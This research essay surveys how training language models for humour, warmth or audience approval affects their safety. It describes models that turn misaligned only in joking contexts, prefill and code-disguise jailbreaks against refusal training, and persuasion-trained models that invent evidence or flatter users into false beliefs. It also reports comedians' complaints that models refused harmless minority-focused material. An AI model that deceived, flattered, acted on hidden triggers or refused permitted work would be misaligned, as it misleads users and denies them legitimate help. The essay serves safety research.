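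*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2025 blog post, describes a small experiment that came close to training on crude humour without the malice. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on 200 correct, harmless answers with a scatological theme, written by Claude. For instance, the answer to a question about what someone might find on a pavement was "Dog poo". The fine-tuned model then answered the eight general questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, 200 times each.

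Most answers were harmless, but the few harmful ones included a wish to hack into government systems and encouragement for a user to mix household cleaning products. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, said that even benign fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on such tests. The author then trained a control model on the same questions with ordinary answers, and it gave fewer harmful responses.

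The control was not quite a fair match, because the model initially gave the scatological answers a lower probability. Their average surprisal was about 6, compared with 3 for the ordinary answers, which is like giving each token a 0.25% chance instead of 5%. Training had to change the model more to fit the scatological answers, and that extra change could have weakened its safety behaviour whatever the answers were about.

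This matters for humour because a good punchline is also meant to be unexpected. But surprise can't be the whole explanation. A commenter rewrote the answers in mystical language, so that excrement on the pavement became "the same awareness that appears as the walker". These answers started with an even higher surprisal, about 7, but led to less misalignment. Another commenter suggested that people who answer ordinary questions with "dog poo" are more likely than average to misbehave in other ways, which fits the account based on characters.

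The original work took an afternoon and used one small model and one LLM judge, so the result needs repeating. A repeat would be more useful if it added a set of clean jokes with the same starting surprisal as the crude ones. If the clean jokes caused as much misalignment, humour or surprise would be a more likely cause than crudeness.

Any test that uses jokes written by people also needs a control that uses human-written text without jokes. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless human-written text could also produce some misaligned answers after 5 to 10 training steps, when the model had become slightly incoherent. Jokes from a forum could have the same effect simply because they don't read like a chatbot's usual output.

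### The goblins

The clearest evidence that a playful style spreads comes from a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

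The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI found that the reward for the personality unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The company also found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. This suggests a loop in which training makes a habit more common, the model's answers go into later training data, and the next model learns the habit from them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures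 more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The goblin episode shows that a reward for a playful style can affect replies to users who never asked for one. It isn't evidence of weaker safety, because the goblin metaphors were harmless. But if a humour reward happened to favour contemptuous phrasing, the same process could carry that into ordinary replies. A company's safety tests might catch the contempt sooner than they caught the goblins, or might not if each example was mild.

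### Changes that appear only in joking contexts

A change in behaviour can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, while the rest were safe and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

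Humour training could produce the same pattern. If a developer mixes a few cruel jokes with a large amount of ordinary chat, the model might pass all the standard tests, which consist of serious questions, and behave badly only after some banter or a request for a roast. Evaluators who rely on the usual distinction between jokes and other behaviour would then miss the problem, because the harmful reply might be serious advice in a conversation that only sounded like comedy.

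One experiment used a request for humour as a cue. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, an instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This was meant to give the model a reason for the odd answers, so that it wouldn't behave that way in general. The technique, called inoculation prompting, mostly worked when the test contained no such instruction.

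The results changed when the researchers added "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked the model its name, using a special answer format from the training data. Some of the trained models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of their answers. This is probably because the instruction resembled the one from training, since telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also made it claim to be Hitler again. The experiment therefore shows only that a harmless request for humour can bring out behaviour learned in earlier training, not that humour is dangerous in itself.

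Dubiński and colleagues ran another test that bears on Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, then tested it with harmless instructions. Misalignment was especially common when these closely matched two of the lines that xAI blamed for the posts, which were about offending people and reflecting a post's tone. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code. Permission to offend may therefore do the most damage in a model that already has a hidden problem, though nobody outside xAI can tell whether Grok had one.

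Further training on good examples reduced these hidden effects but did not always remove them. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, training it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero on the standard questions. When an instruction resembling the coding tasks was added, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without it.

A test of humour training could copy the fishing questions by pairing each serious prompt with a version that sounds like comedy. "How do I make a quick buck?" might go with "How do I make a quick buck at an open-mic night?", and a dangerous request could come both on its own and after several turns of banter. The original model should answer the same pairs, in case banter weakens its safety behaviour too. The test would also need many answers. If 0.41% of answers were misaligned, a sample of 400 would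 contain none about a fifth of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 730.

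## Can a model be made funnier without becoming more harmful?

A model can probably be made funnier without becoming more harmful if the harm score is accurate, though it would be slightly less funny than one optimised for humour alone. The measured link between humour and harm in models' jokes is weak, so a large enough batch should contain a joke that is less harmful than the funniest one and nearly as funny. Finding that joke is harder, because automatic judges make mistakes about both humour and harm.

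Telling a model not to offend did little to reduce toxicity in Dogra and colleagues' test. Filtering the training jokes looks more promising, since the volunteers for *CleanComedy* found the human-written jokes that passed the filter less offensive and no less funny. But that filter dropped every joke about religion, nationality or disability, including jokes that people tell about their own lives. It also can't remove stereotypes that a model has learned from the rest of its training text.

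Another option is to let the model write freely, discard the harmful jokes and keep the funniest of the rest. How much humour this loses depends on the number of candidates. Suppose that 35% of the jokes are toxic, that toxicity and humour correlate at 0.21, and that the screening makes no mistakes. With five candidates, screening lowers the humour score of the best joke from 1.16 to about 0.7 standard deviations above average. With a hundred, it lowers the score only from 2.5 to 2.2, because plenty of good jokes remain. A newer model that rarely writes toxic jokes would lose almost no humour.

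### A penalty or a limit

Screening is a constrained version of the usual goal:

j* = argmax H(j), subject to T(j) ≤ c

Here T is the harm score and c is the most harm the developer will accept. The joint version has no limit and subtracts a penalty instead:

j* = argmax [H(j) − λT(j)]

The weight λ is the amount of humour the developer will give up to avoid one point of harm.

A small weight on harm can be enough to stop average harm from rising. If the humour and harm scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, and the combined score is humour minus λ times harm, the covariance between the combined score and harm is r − λ. This is zero when λ equals r, so picking the joke with the highest combined score does not change average harm. If the scores are jointly normal, the gain in humour is multiplied by √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.21, the developer gives up about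 2% of the gain to prevent any rise in average toxicity. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the loss would be only 13%.

The average can stay the same even when some very harmful jokes win, and the two versions differ on this point. For example, here are five ways to finish "My uncle gave up accountancy and opened a bakery", with made-up scores out of 10.

| Punchline | Humour | Harm | Combined, λ = 0.5 | Combined, λ = 0.8 |
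|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He kneaded the dough." | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "At last he can cook something legal." | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | **5.2** |
| "Every loaf is plain, and he files them by date." | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| A jibe about his weight | 8 | 6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| An ethnic insult about his customers | 10 | 8 | **6.0** | 3.6 |

A harm limit of 3 selects the plain loaves. A harm penalty weight of 0.5 selects the ethnic insult, because it is funny enough to outweigh its penalty. Raising the weight to 0.8 selects the joke about legal cooking.

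The plain loaves would not win at any weight, because they beat the legal cooking only if λ is below 0.5 and the ethnic insult only if λ is above 0.6. As the developer lowers the weight past about 0.57, the choice jumps straight from a mild joke to the worst one. A limit therefore suits harm that no amount of humour could justify, while a weight suits degrees of rudeness. A developer could use both.

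The combined score can also serve as a training reward. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, training with a moderate drift penalty (β = 2) raised the share of plain-loaves jokes from 50% to 73%. Giving harm a weight of 1 would cut that share to 38%. But training only makes harmful jokes less likely, so a developer who wants a firm limit still needs to screen the output.

### When the harm score is wrong

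If the ethnic insult contains no slur and relies on the reader to supply the stereotype, a scorer that depends on vocabulary might give it 2 for harm instead of 8. The insult would then fall under the limit of 3 and win on humour. It would also win with a weight of 0.8, scoring 8.4, and another joke would beat it only if the weight exceeded 2.5.

Errors in the other direction reduce humour. If the scorer gives the plain loaves 4 instead of 3, the limit rules them out and the developer gets a less funny joke. With a weight of 0.8, the same error lowers their total by only 0.8 points. Limits are therefore more sensitive than weights to small errors near the cutoff.

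Picking the funniest jokes can also undo part of the screening. A screen that catches 90% of harmful jokes and passes all the others would cut a 3% harm rate to about 0.3%. By the earlier calculation, picking the funniest of a hundred jokes that pass could then raise the rate to about 1.2%. A developer should therefore check the jokes selected this way rather than a random sample.

### Jokes in place of refusals

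Humour can also be a safety measure. In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer harmful requests with a harmless joke. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama offered a recipe for "Laughing Powder".

The method addresses a weakness of stock refusals. Much of a model's safety training affects only the first few words of a reply, such as "I cannot". If an attacker forces the reply to begin with "Sure, here is", the model may go on to give the harmful answer. With this method, the model can tell an absurd story instead, after either opening.

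The training set contained only 400 pairs of replies. For 200 harmful requests, the preferred reply was a joke written by GPT-4o and the rejected one was a harmful answer from a model with few safeguards. For 200 ordinary requests, the preferred reply was a plain answer and the rejected one was a joke, so the models also learned when not to joke. The training algorithm, ORPO, resembles DPO but doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model.

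Llama refused 96% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 2% afterwards. It joked in 95% of its replies, and the share of replies that an LLM judge called safe rose from 97% to 100%. The table shows how both models performed on ordinary tasks and against attacks on the opening words.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe when the attacker writes the opening words | 41% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
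| Safe, average over five attacks of this type | 63% | 99% | 7% | 97% |
| Correct on 500 exam questions | 58% | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| Answered harmless requests that sound dangerous | 95% | 95% | 97% | 94% |

The training did little damage to performance on ordinary tasks. Llama answered 14 more exam questions correctly, which may be due to chance. Mistral became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but two rival defences did far worse, cutting its rate of helpful answers to 38% and 26%.

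As a control, Wu and colleagues repeated the Llama training with the same harmful requests but made a stock refusal the preferred reply. Against one of the strongest attacks, about 95% of the joking model's replies were safe, compared with 3% for the model trained on stock refusals. The improvement therefore came from the jokes, and not merely from the extra safety training.

These results are good evidence that training a model on jokes need not make it less safe when it isn't joking. However, the jokes in this training were themselves the safe answer, and the training discouraged joking everywhere else. A model trained to be funny in general might behave differently.

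The defence was weaker against requests disguised as computer code. One such request got a trained model to outline a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, which can cause fatal botulism. The safety judge checked only whether a reply gave real help with the harm, or encouraged or normalised it, so a silly joke to someone who is suicidal could count as safe.

### Newer models and safety labels

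In *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026), Cui and colleagues retested HumorReject on six newer models, using 300 harmful requests. They also checked the replies for toxicity and stereotypes, which the original study had not done. The table gives the averages.

| Share of replies | Ordinary model | With HumorReject |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 87% | 30% |
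| Safe | 92% | 97% |
| Amusing or hilarious | 2% | 92% |
| Toxic, mildly or severely | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Subtle stereotype | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Strong stereotype | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Replies with subtle stereotypes doubled, but the percentages imply only about 25 instead of 12, out of roughly 1,750. Joking about harmful requests does seem to bring in a few stereotypes, but the gain in safety was much larger, with about 90 more safe replies over the same set.

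Most of that gain came from the models that had been least safe. The share of safe replies rose from 85% to 99% for Doubao-2.1 and from 80% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4, but fell slightly for GPT-5-mini, from 98% to 97%. GPT-5.6 still refused 82% of the requests, and the judge found 79% of its replies funny, which means that many replies must have both refused and joked.

Cui and colleagues don't specify how they applied HumorReject, but they describe a model "instructed" to stay humorous and safe, which suggests they used a prompt rather than the original training. Wu and colleagues had warned that prompting is a weaker form of the defence, because some small models follow the prompt poorly and any model loses the protection without it. The retest may therefore understate what training could achieve.

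Cui and colleagues also tried adding safety labels. They gave three models pairs of texts to imitate, each with a serious version labelled safe and a harmful joke labelled unsafe. When they combined these labels with HumorReject, toxicity and stereotypes fell slightly, refusals rose, and humour fell substantially. The labels seem to have made the models less likely to joke, but not much better at finding harmless jokes. Some of the humour may have been lost because refusals replaced jokes. Rating humour separately for the replies that didn't refuse would show how much.

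### What caution costs comedians

Restrictions can also remove material that harms nobody. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Half took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the rest took part online later. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

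The comedians mostly enjoyed the session but thought the jokes were weak. On average, they rated the models 55 out of 100 as creative tools, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. One comedian compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Many found the models useful for a first draft or the structure of a sketch, and then wrote the funny parts themselves.

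Several comedians blamed moderation. A model refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women, citing its commitment to a "respectful and inclusive environment", but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. Another comedian said that a model had removed the gay language from their material. A third, who writes dark comedy, said that the model stopped helping, seemingly because it had flagged a suicide risk. Participants argued that such filters suppress the perspectives of the minorities they are meant to protect. They also wanted to moderate the output themselves, since a writer can leave out a bad line.

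In terms of the two objectives, these comedians were describing errors in the harm score that affect some comedians more than others. A scorer that treats the mention of a minority as a sign of harm will penalise comedians from that minority most, because they draw much of their material from their own lives. Welbl and colleagues' finding about texts containing the word "gay" makes this plausible.

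The complaints about blandness are harder to attribute to moderation, because the comedians also blamed the models' lack of personal experience, their lack of information about the audience and their tendency to predict likely words. Loosening the filters would fix none of these. Mirowski and colleagues had expected complaints about stereotypes, censorship and blandness, and asked about them in the discussions, which may have encouraged participants to raise them. The study didn't compare the same model with and without its filters, so it can't show how much humour moderation removed.

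The later survey of 45 stand-up comedians by Cui and colleagues only partly supports the earlier findings. Few of the comedians who used AI had often run into safety refusals. Those who had run into any were more eager than the other users to use AI more in future, perhaps because heavy users both get more refusals and find the tools more useful. The published results don't cover blandness or the treatment of minorities, so they neither confirm nor contradict the most serious complaints from 2023.

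### OpenAI's rules on jokes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, shows how one company decides which jokes to allow. It bans hateful content aimed at protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The ban covers slurs, insults and demeaning language, and no user or business customer can switch it off. It therefore works like a harm limit, with no exception for content that is funny.

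Abuse of individuals is different in that models should avoid it by default, but a user can ask for it. In one example, a short, balding professor of computer science asks for a roast. The approved answer makes fun of the professor's height and hairline, and a refusal counts as a violation. Swearing is also acceptable when the user wants it, as in a request for obscene rap lyrics about cats.

OpenAI also specifies how a model should refuse. If someone asks for "hilarious racist jokes", the model should decline briefly and offer sharp jokes that don't demean anyone. Telling the user that racism is wrong and that everyone deserves kindness counts as a violation, because it is preachy. Under a similar rule, a model may speak in an Italian accent on request but shouldn't exaggerate it into a caricature.

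Satire is less clear-cut. A model may depict hateful content in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as it doesn't endorse the hatred. The earlier joke about the uncle who calls immigrants lazy seems to qualify as critical, but the model has to recognise that the uncle is the target. A model may also translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive text that the user supplies, such as a comedian's own script, but it may not add new forbidden material. It could fix the grammar of a nasty joke but not make the joke nastier.

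These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on humour or hateful content, though both revisions included unspecified minor edits. The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow them.

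### Training a model to read the situation

A model with a low harm score can still break such rules, because the same joke can suit one conversation and not another. OpenAI asks for "context-appropriate humor", and wants a model to offer someone who is suicidal sympathy and details of where to get help. The humorous persona from Maiya and colleagues' character training was trained with a similar aim, but the tests described above covered its other behaviour, not harm within its jokes.

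HumorReject's training pairs suggest a way to teach this kind of judgement, because they reward a joke in one situation and a plain answer in another. A developer could build subtler pairs from requests that differ in one respect, such as a request to roast the user and a request to roast a footballer who has just died. The preferred reply would be a joke in the first case and a refusal in the second. Testing would need to count both jokes that should have been refusals and refusals that should have been jokes, because a model that refused everything would make only the second kind of error.

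Even a well-trained model would often lack the facts it needs. A comedy club audience can see who is telling a joke about disability, but a chatbot has to rely on what the user says. If it writes harsher material for people who claim to belong to the group, anyone can get that material by lying, but ignoring such claims means treating disabled comedians like outsiders mocking disabled people.

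## What does humour show about other open-ended tasks?

Findings about humour are most likely to carry over to tasks that, like humour, have no correct answer, are rewarded according to an audience's reaction, and get a stronger reaction when the content is harmful. In experiments on persuasion and social media, training models on an audience's reaction often made them less truthful. The results for abuse and stereotypes, the harms that researchers usually measure in jokes, are much less consistent.

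A developer can check a program that sorts names by running it and looking at the list, but has to rely on somebody's opinion to judge a short story, because a story has no correct version. Many tasks fall between these two. A sales pitch for a phone case has no correct version either, but anyone with the product description can check a claim that the case is made of silicone. This makes some kinds of harm, such as false claims, easier to measure in advertising than in humour, since nobody takes a punchline like "He files them by date" as a factual claim.

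### Training on an audience's reaction

Advertising has an obvious audience reaction to use as a reward, such as clicks or purchases, but a hospital discharge summary doesn't, because it has to inform the next doctor accurately whether or not the doctor enjoys it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the reactions of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the one they preferred. The models were then fine-tuned on the majority's choices. This best-of-2 selection is similar to Ajayi and Mitra's method for jokes. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's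 comments.

GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for harm. The table gives the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

| Harm | Model | Win rate | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
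| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in campaign messages | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
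| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained less disinformation. Some of the increases were small. The number of Llama pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27, while the number of Qwen social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. In one post from a model given the second version of the training, the death toll of a bombing changed from at least 78 to 80.

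The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19% and 18% relative to the original models. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%. On social media, engagement rose in all four combinations of model and training method, but disinformation fell in three of them. As with humour, whether optimisation increases or reduces harmful behaviour can depend on whose preferences determine the reward.

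People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports using the simulated audience as a guide to what sells. It doesn't show that false claims won those comparisons, and buyers who know the product might reject pitches that make them.

The cause of the harm is uncertain because no copy of the model was trained on randomly chosen pitches as a control. In the first version of the training, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15, although its win rate was only 50.1%. Fine-tuning on any of its own pitches might have had the same effect. Adding the control would show how much of the harm comes from the audience's preferences.

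Even with that control, the experiment would only show harm within the task. El and Zou call the effect emergent misalignment, but they measured it in the kind of message that each model had learned to write. For humour, the equivalent claim is that training for funniness makes jokes more harmful, not that it weakens safety elsewhere.

Other work on audience rewards has not measured harm at all. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, trained Gemma-2B to write posts that would spread through a simulated network. If s is a post's sentiment and x is a user's opinion, both from 0 to 1, the user engages when

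|s − x| ≤ 0.2

The reward was the square root of the number of engaged users times a readability score. The model learned to write negative posts for negative networks, despite its usual tendency to be positive. But this setup can't show whether hostility increases engagement, because a measured criticism and a vicious one with the same sentiment score engage the same users. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) describes a system that rewrites posts to spread further, and also leaves safety to future work.

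### Winning over a juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger increase in dishonesty, in an experiment based on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and rated its belief in a conviction from 0 to 1 after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that rating, plus a small bonus for correct format.

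With a sceptical juror whose belief started at 0.1, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. This fabrication also carried over to two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Both tasks still involve persuasion, so this is a narrower generalisation than one from jokes to dangerous requests.

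The smaller prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training with the sceptical one. A humour judge that is hard to amuse might put similar pressure on a comic model, which would be worth testing.

Wei and colleagues also made a comparison that is missing from Dogra and colleagues' study of jokes. They correlated the use of each of 42 persuasive strategies with the juror's final belief, after removing the average differences between cases, prompts and models. This adjustment matters because some cases have stronger evidence than others, just as some joke setups are funnier. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change their mind were among the strategies most strongly linked to success. Logical argument and some other honest strategies also had positive links, so the reward didn't require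 dishonesty, but it gave the model no incentive to prefer honest strategies.

The same model played the juror and identified the strategies, which is a weakness. If it overreacts to forceful language, it may both find an argument persuasive and label it coercive. A single judge can mistakenly link humour to stereotypes in a similar way. The count of invented claims is probably more reliable, because the judge could compare each claim with the evidence.

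Teaching the prosecutors to recognise invented claims didn't stop them from inventing more. They became almost perfect at the recognition task but used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before. A direct penalty worked better:

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of dishonest or coercive strategies

Since the sceptical juror's belief could rise by at most 0.9, three such strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. The penalty cut the number of these strategies by more than half, but belief shifts grew by only 27% and 26% for the two prosecutors, compared with about 76% and 132% in the main runs without a penalty. Showing the models honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini beforehand improved both honesty and persuasiveness. The smaller prosecutor gained more in honesty, and the larger one more in persuasiveness. The loss in persuasiveness from the penalty was much greater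 than the few per cent loss in humour that a weak correlation would imply for jokes, perhaps because lying is more useful to a prosecutor than a stereotype is to a comedian.

### Does harm raise the reaction?

Political posts seem to have this feature, since hostility can attract attention. A letter of condolence does not, because an insult would ruin it for almost any reader.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on real social media platforms. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), researchers had 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments that an algorithm rated as toxic, but only for randomly chosen users. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* reports that this reduced the time people spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements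 they saw. It also made the users' own posts less toxic. Because the users were chosen at random, this is evidence of cause and effect, unlike correlations between harm and humour scores.

People can engage more with a feed without being happier with what they see. In a randomised experiment on Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement-based ranking showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, but users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, though it may also have shown them more posts from their own side.

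People who rate jokes from 1 to 5 are stating a preference, while a click or a long viewing time on social media may only reflect curiosity. A developer who rewards a comic model for long viewing times may therefore get harsher material than one who asks people what they found funny.

The link weakens or reverses in several other studies. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are language models. Accounts that posted toxic content got more engagement than those that didn't, but 80% of the toxic accounts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more engagement on their toxic posts, so a program that kept only the most popular posts might select mainly from those accounts.

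Results for climate comments are also mixed. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) fine-tuned models on YouTube comments and estimated how much engagement their output would attract. Training on the most-liked comments raised the estimate from 2.20 to 7.25. A model trained on climate denial scored 1.91, compared with 3.23 for one trained on comments that accepted climate change. Extreme denial scored higher than denial, at 2.37, but still below the model trained on acceptance.

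*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) is the most relevant exception for humour because it uses votes from Reddit, the source of one of Dogra and colleagues' humour scorers. Scott and Roberts trained a reward model to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered, then used this reward to train six language models, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

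Toxicity mostly fell when models were trained with ordinary prompts. Falcon-7B's score dropped from 0.068 to 0.038 with these prompts but rose to 0.078 with Reddit conversations. Across the models, toxicity was as likely to fall as to rise with Reddit conversations. All six models trained with ordinary prompts also improved overall on a test of stereotypes, except on racial bias. A reward based on Reddit votes therefore doesn't automatically make a model more abusive, and the training prompts can matter as much as the reward.

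Scott and Roberts removed explicit content from the Reddit data, which may have made the reward milder. They describe the models as better at humour, but they tested only whether a model could recognise a joke. Scores rose from 0.49–0.51 to at most 0.535, and guessing would score about 0.5. The models could barely tell jokes from serious text, so the experiment provides evidence about Reddit approval but little about funniness. Truthfulness fell with both kinds of prompt.

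### Training a model to be warm

Companionship depends on another social quality, warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training for warmth has side effects. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, without using an audience reward.

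The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, which is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

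Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The damage therefore depended on the particular style, not just on fine-tuning on a new one. Warm replies were shorter, but the warm models' error rates were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in a prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

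The likely explanation is that people who want to seem warm often soften or avoid unwelcome truths, so a model learns the two habits together. The rewriting could also have introduced some softening, since the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies. If the first explanation is right, the side effects of training a model on a style depend on what usually accompanies that style in human writing. Jokes often come with exaggeration and irony, so humour training might make a model less accurate even if the model doesn't become more abusive.

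Warmth training barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests, and most of them kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Tests of a model trained for humour should therefore also include factual questions from users who are sad or mistaken. Training separate copies of one model on funny, warm and neutral versions of the same conversations would show whether humour has side effects of its own.

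### Why fiction may be different

Researchers do not appear to have run a comparable experiment on fiction or scripts, training a model on readers' ratings and measuring harm in its stories before and after. The results for sales and courtrooms are a poor substitute because the main harm in those settings is falsehood, and making things up is a normal part of writing fiction.

The findings about jokes may not transfer well either. If benign violation theory is right, a joke has to break some norm to be funny, whereas a love poem or a description of a lake can work without breaking one. Many stories contain cruelty, but usually a character breaks the norm and the story can present it as wrong. In a novel about a rent strike, a landlord might call the tenants "animals" and lose in the end. The insult makes the landlord a better villain without encouraging readers to agree with it.

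A toxicity classifier would probably flag the landlord's speech anyway. If readers like stories with convincing villains, a study that used the usual method for jokes would find that toxicity and quality rise together. Choosing the best stories would then seem to select for harm, and a penalty on toxicity would remove the villains. Jokes like the one about the uncle who calls immigrants lazy raise the same problem, but it probably affects a much larger share of fiction than of jokes.

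Some content is harmful even in fiction. Working instructions for a poison are just as dangerous when a character recites them. A story can also endorse what it depicts, for example by presenting stalking as proof of love. As with pictures, some stereotypes show up only across a collection, for instance if every cleaner in a thousand stories is an immigrant. Raters would therefore need to judge what a story invites readers to accept, check separately for usable instructions, and look for patterns across many stories.

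Differences in length may also limit how well findings about humour apply to fiction. A stereotype is a useful shortcut in a short joke, but a novelist has several hundred pages to develop a character. If stereotypes help jokes because jokes are short, the finding should apply better to advertising slogans and social media posts than to novels. Researchers could test this by asking a model for 50-word and 2,000-word stories from the same premises, then checking whether readers' preference for stereotyped characters is weaker for the longer stories.
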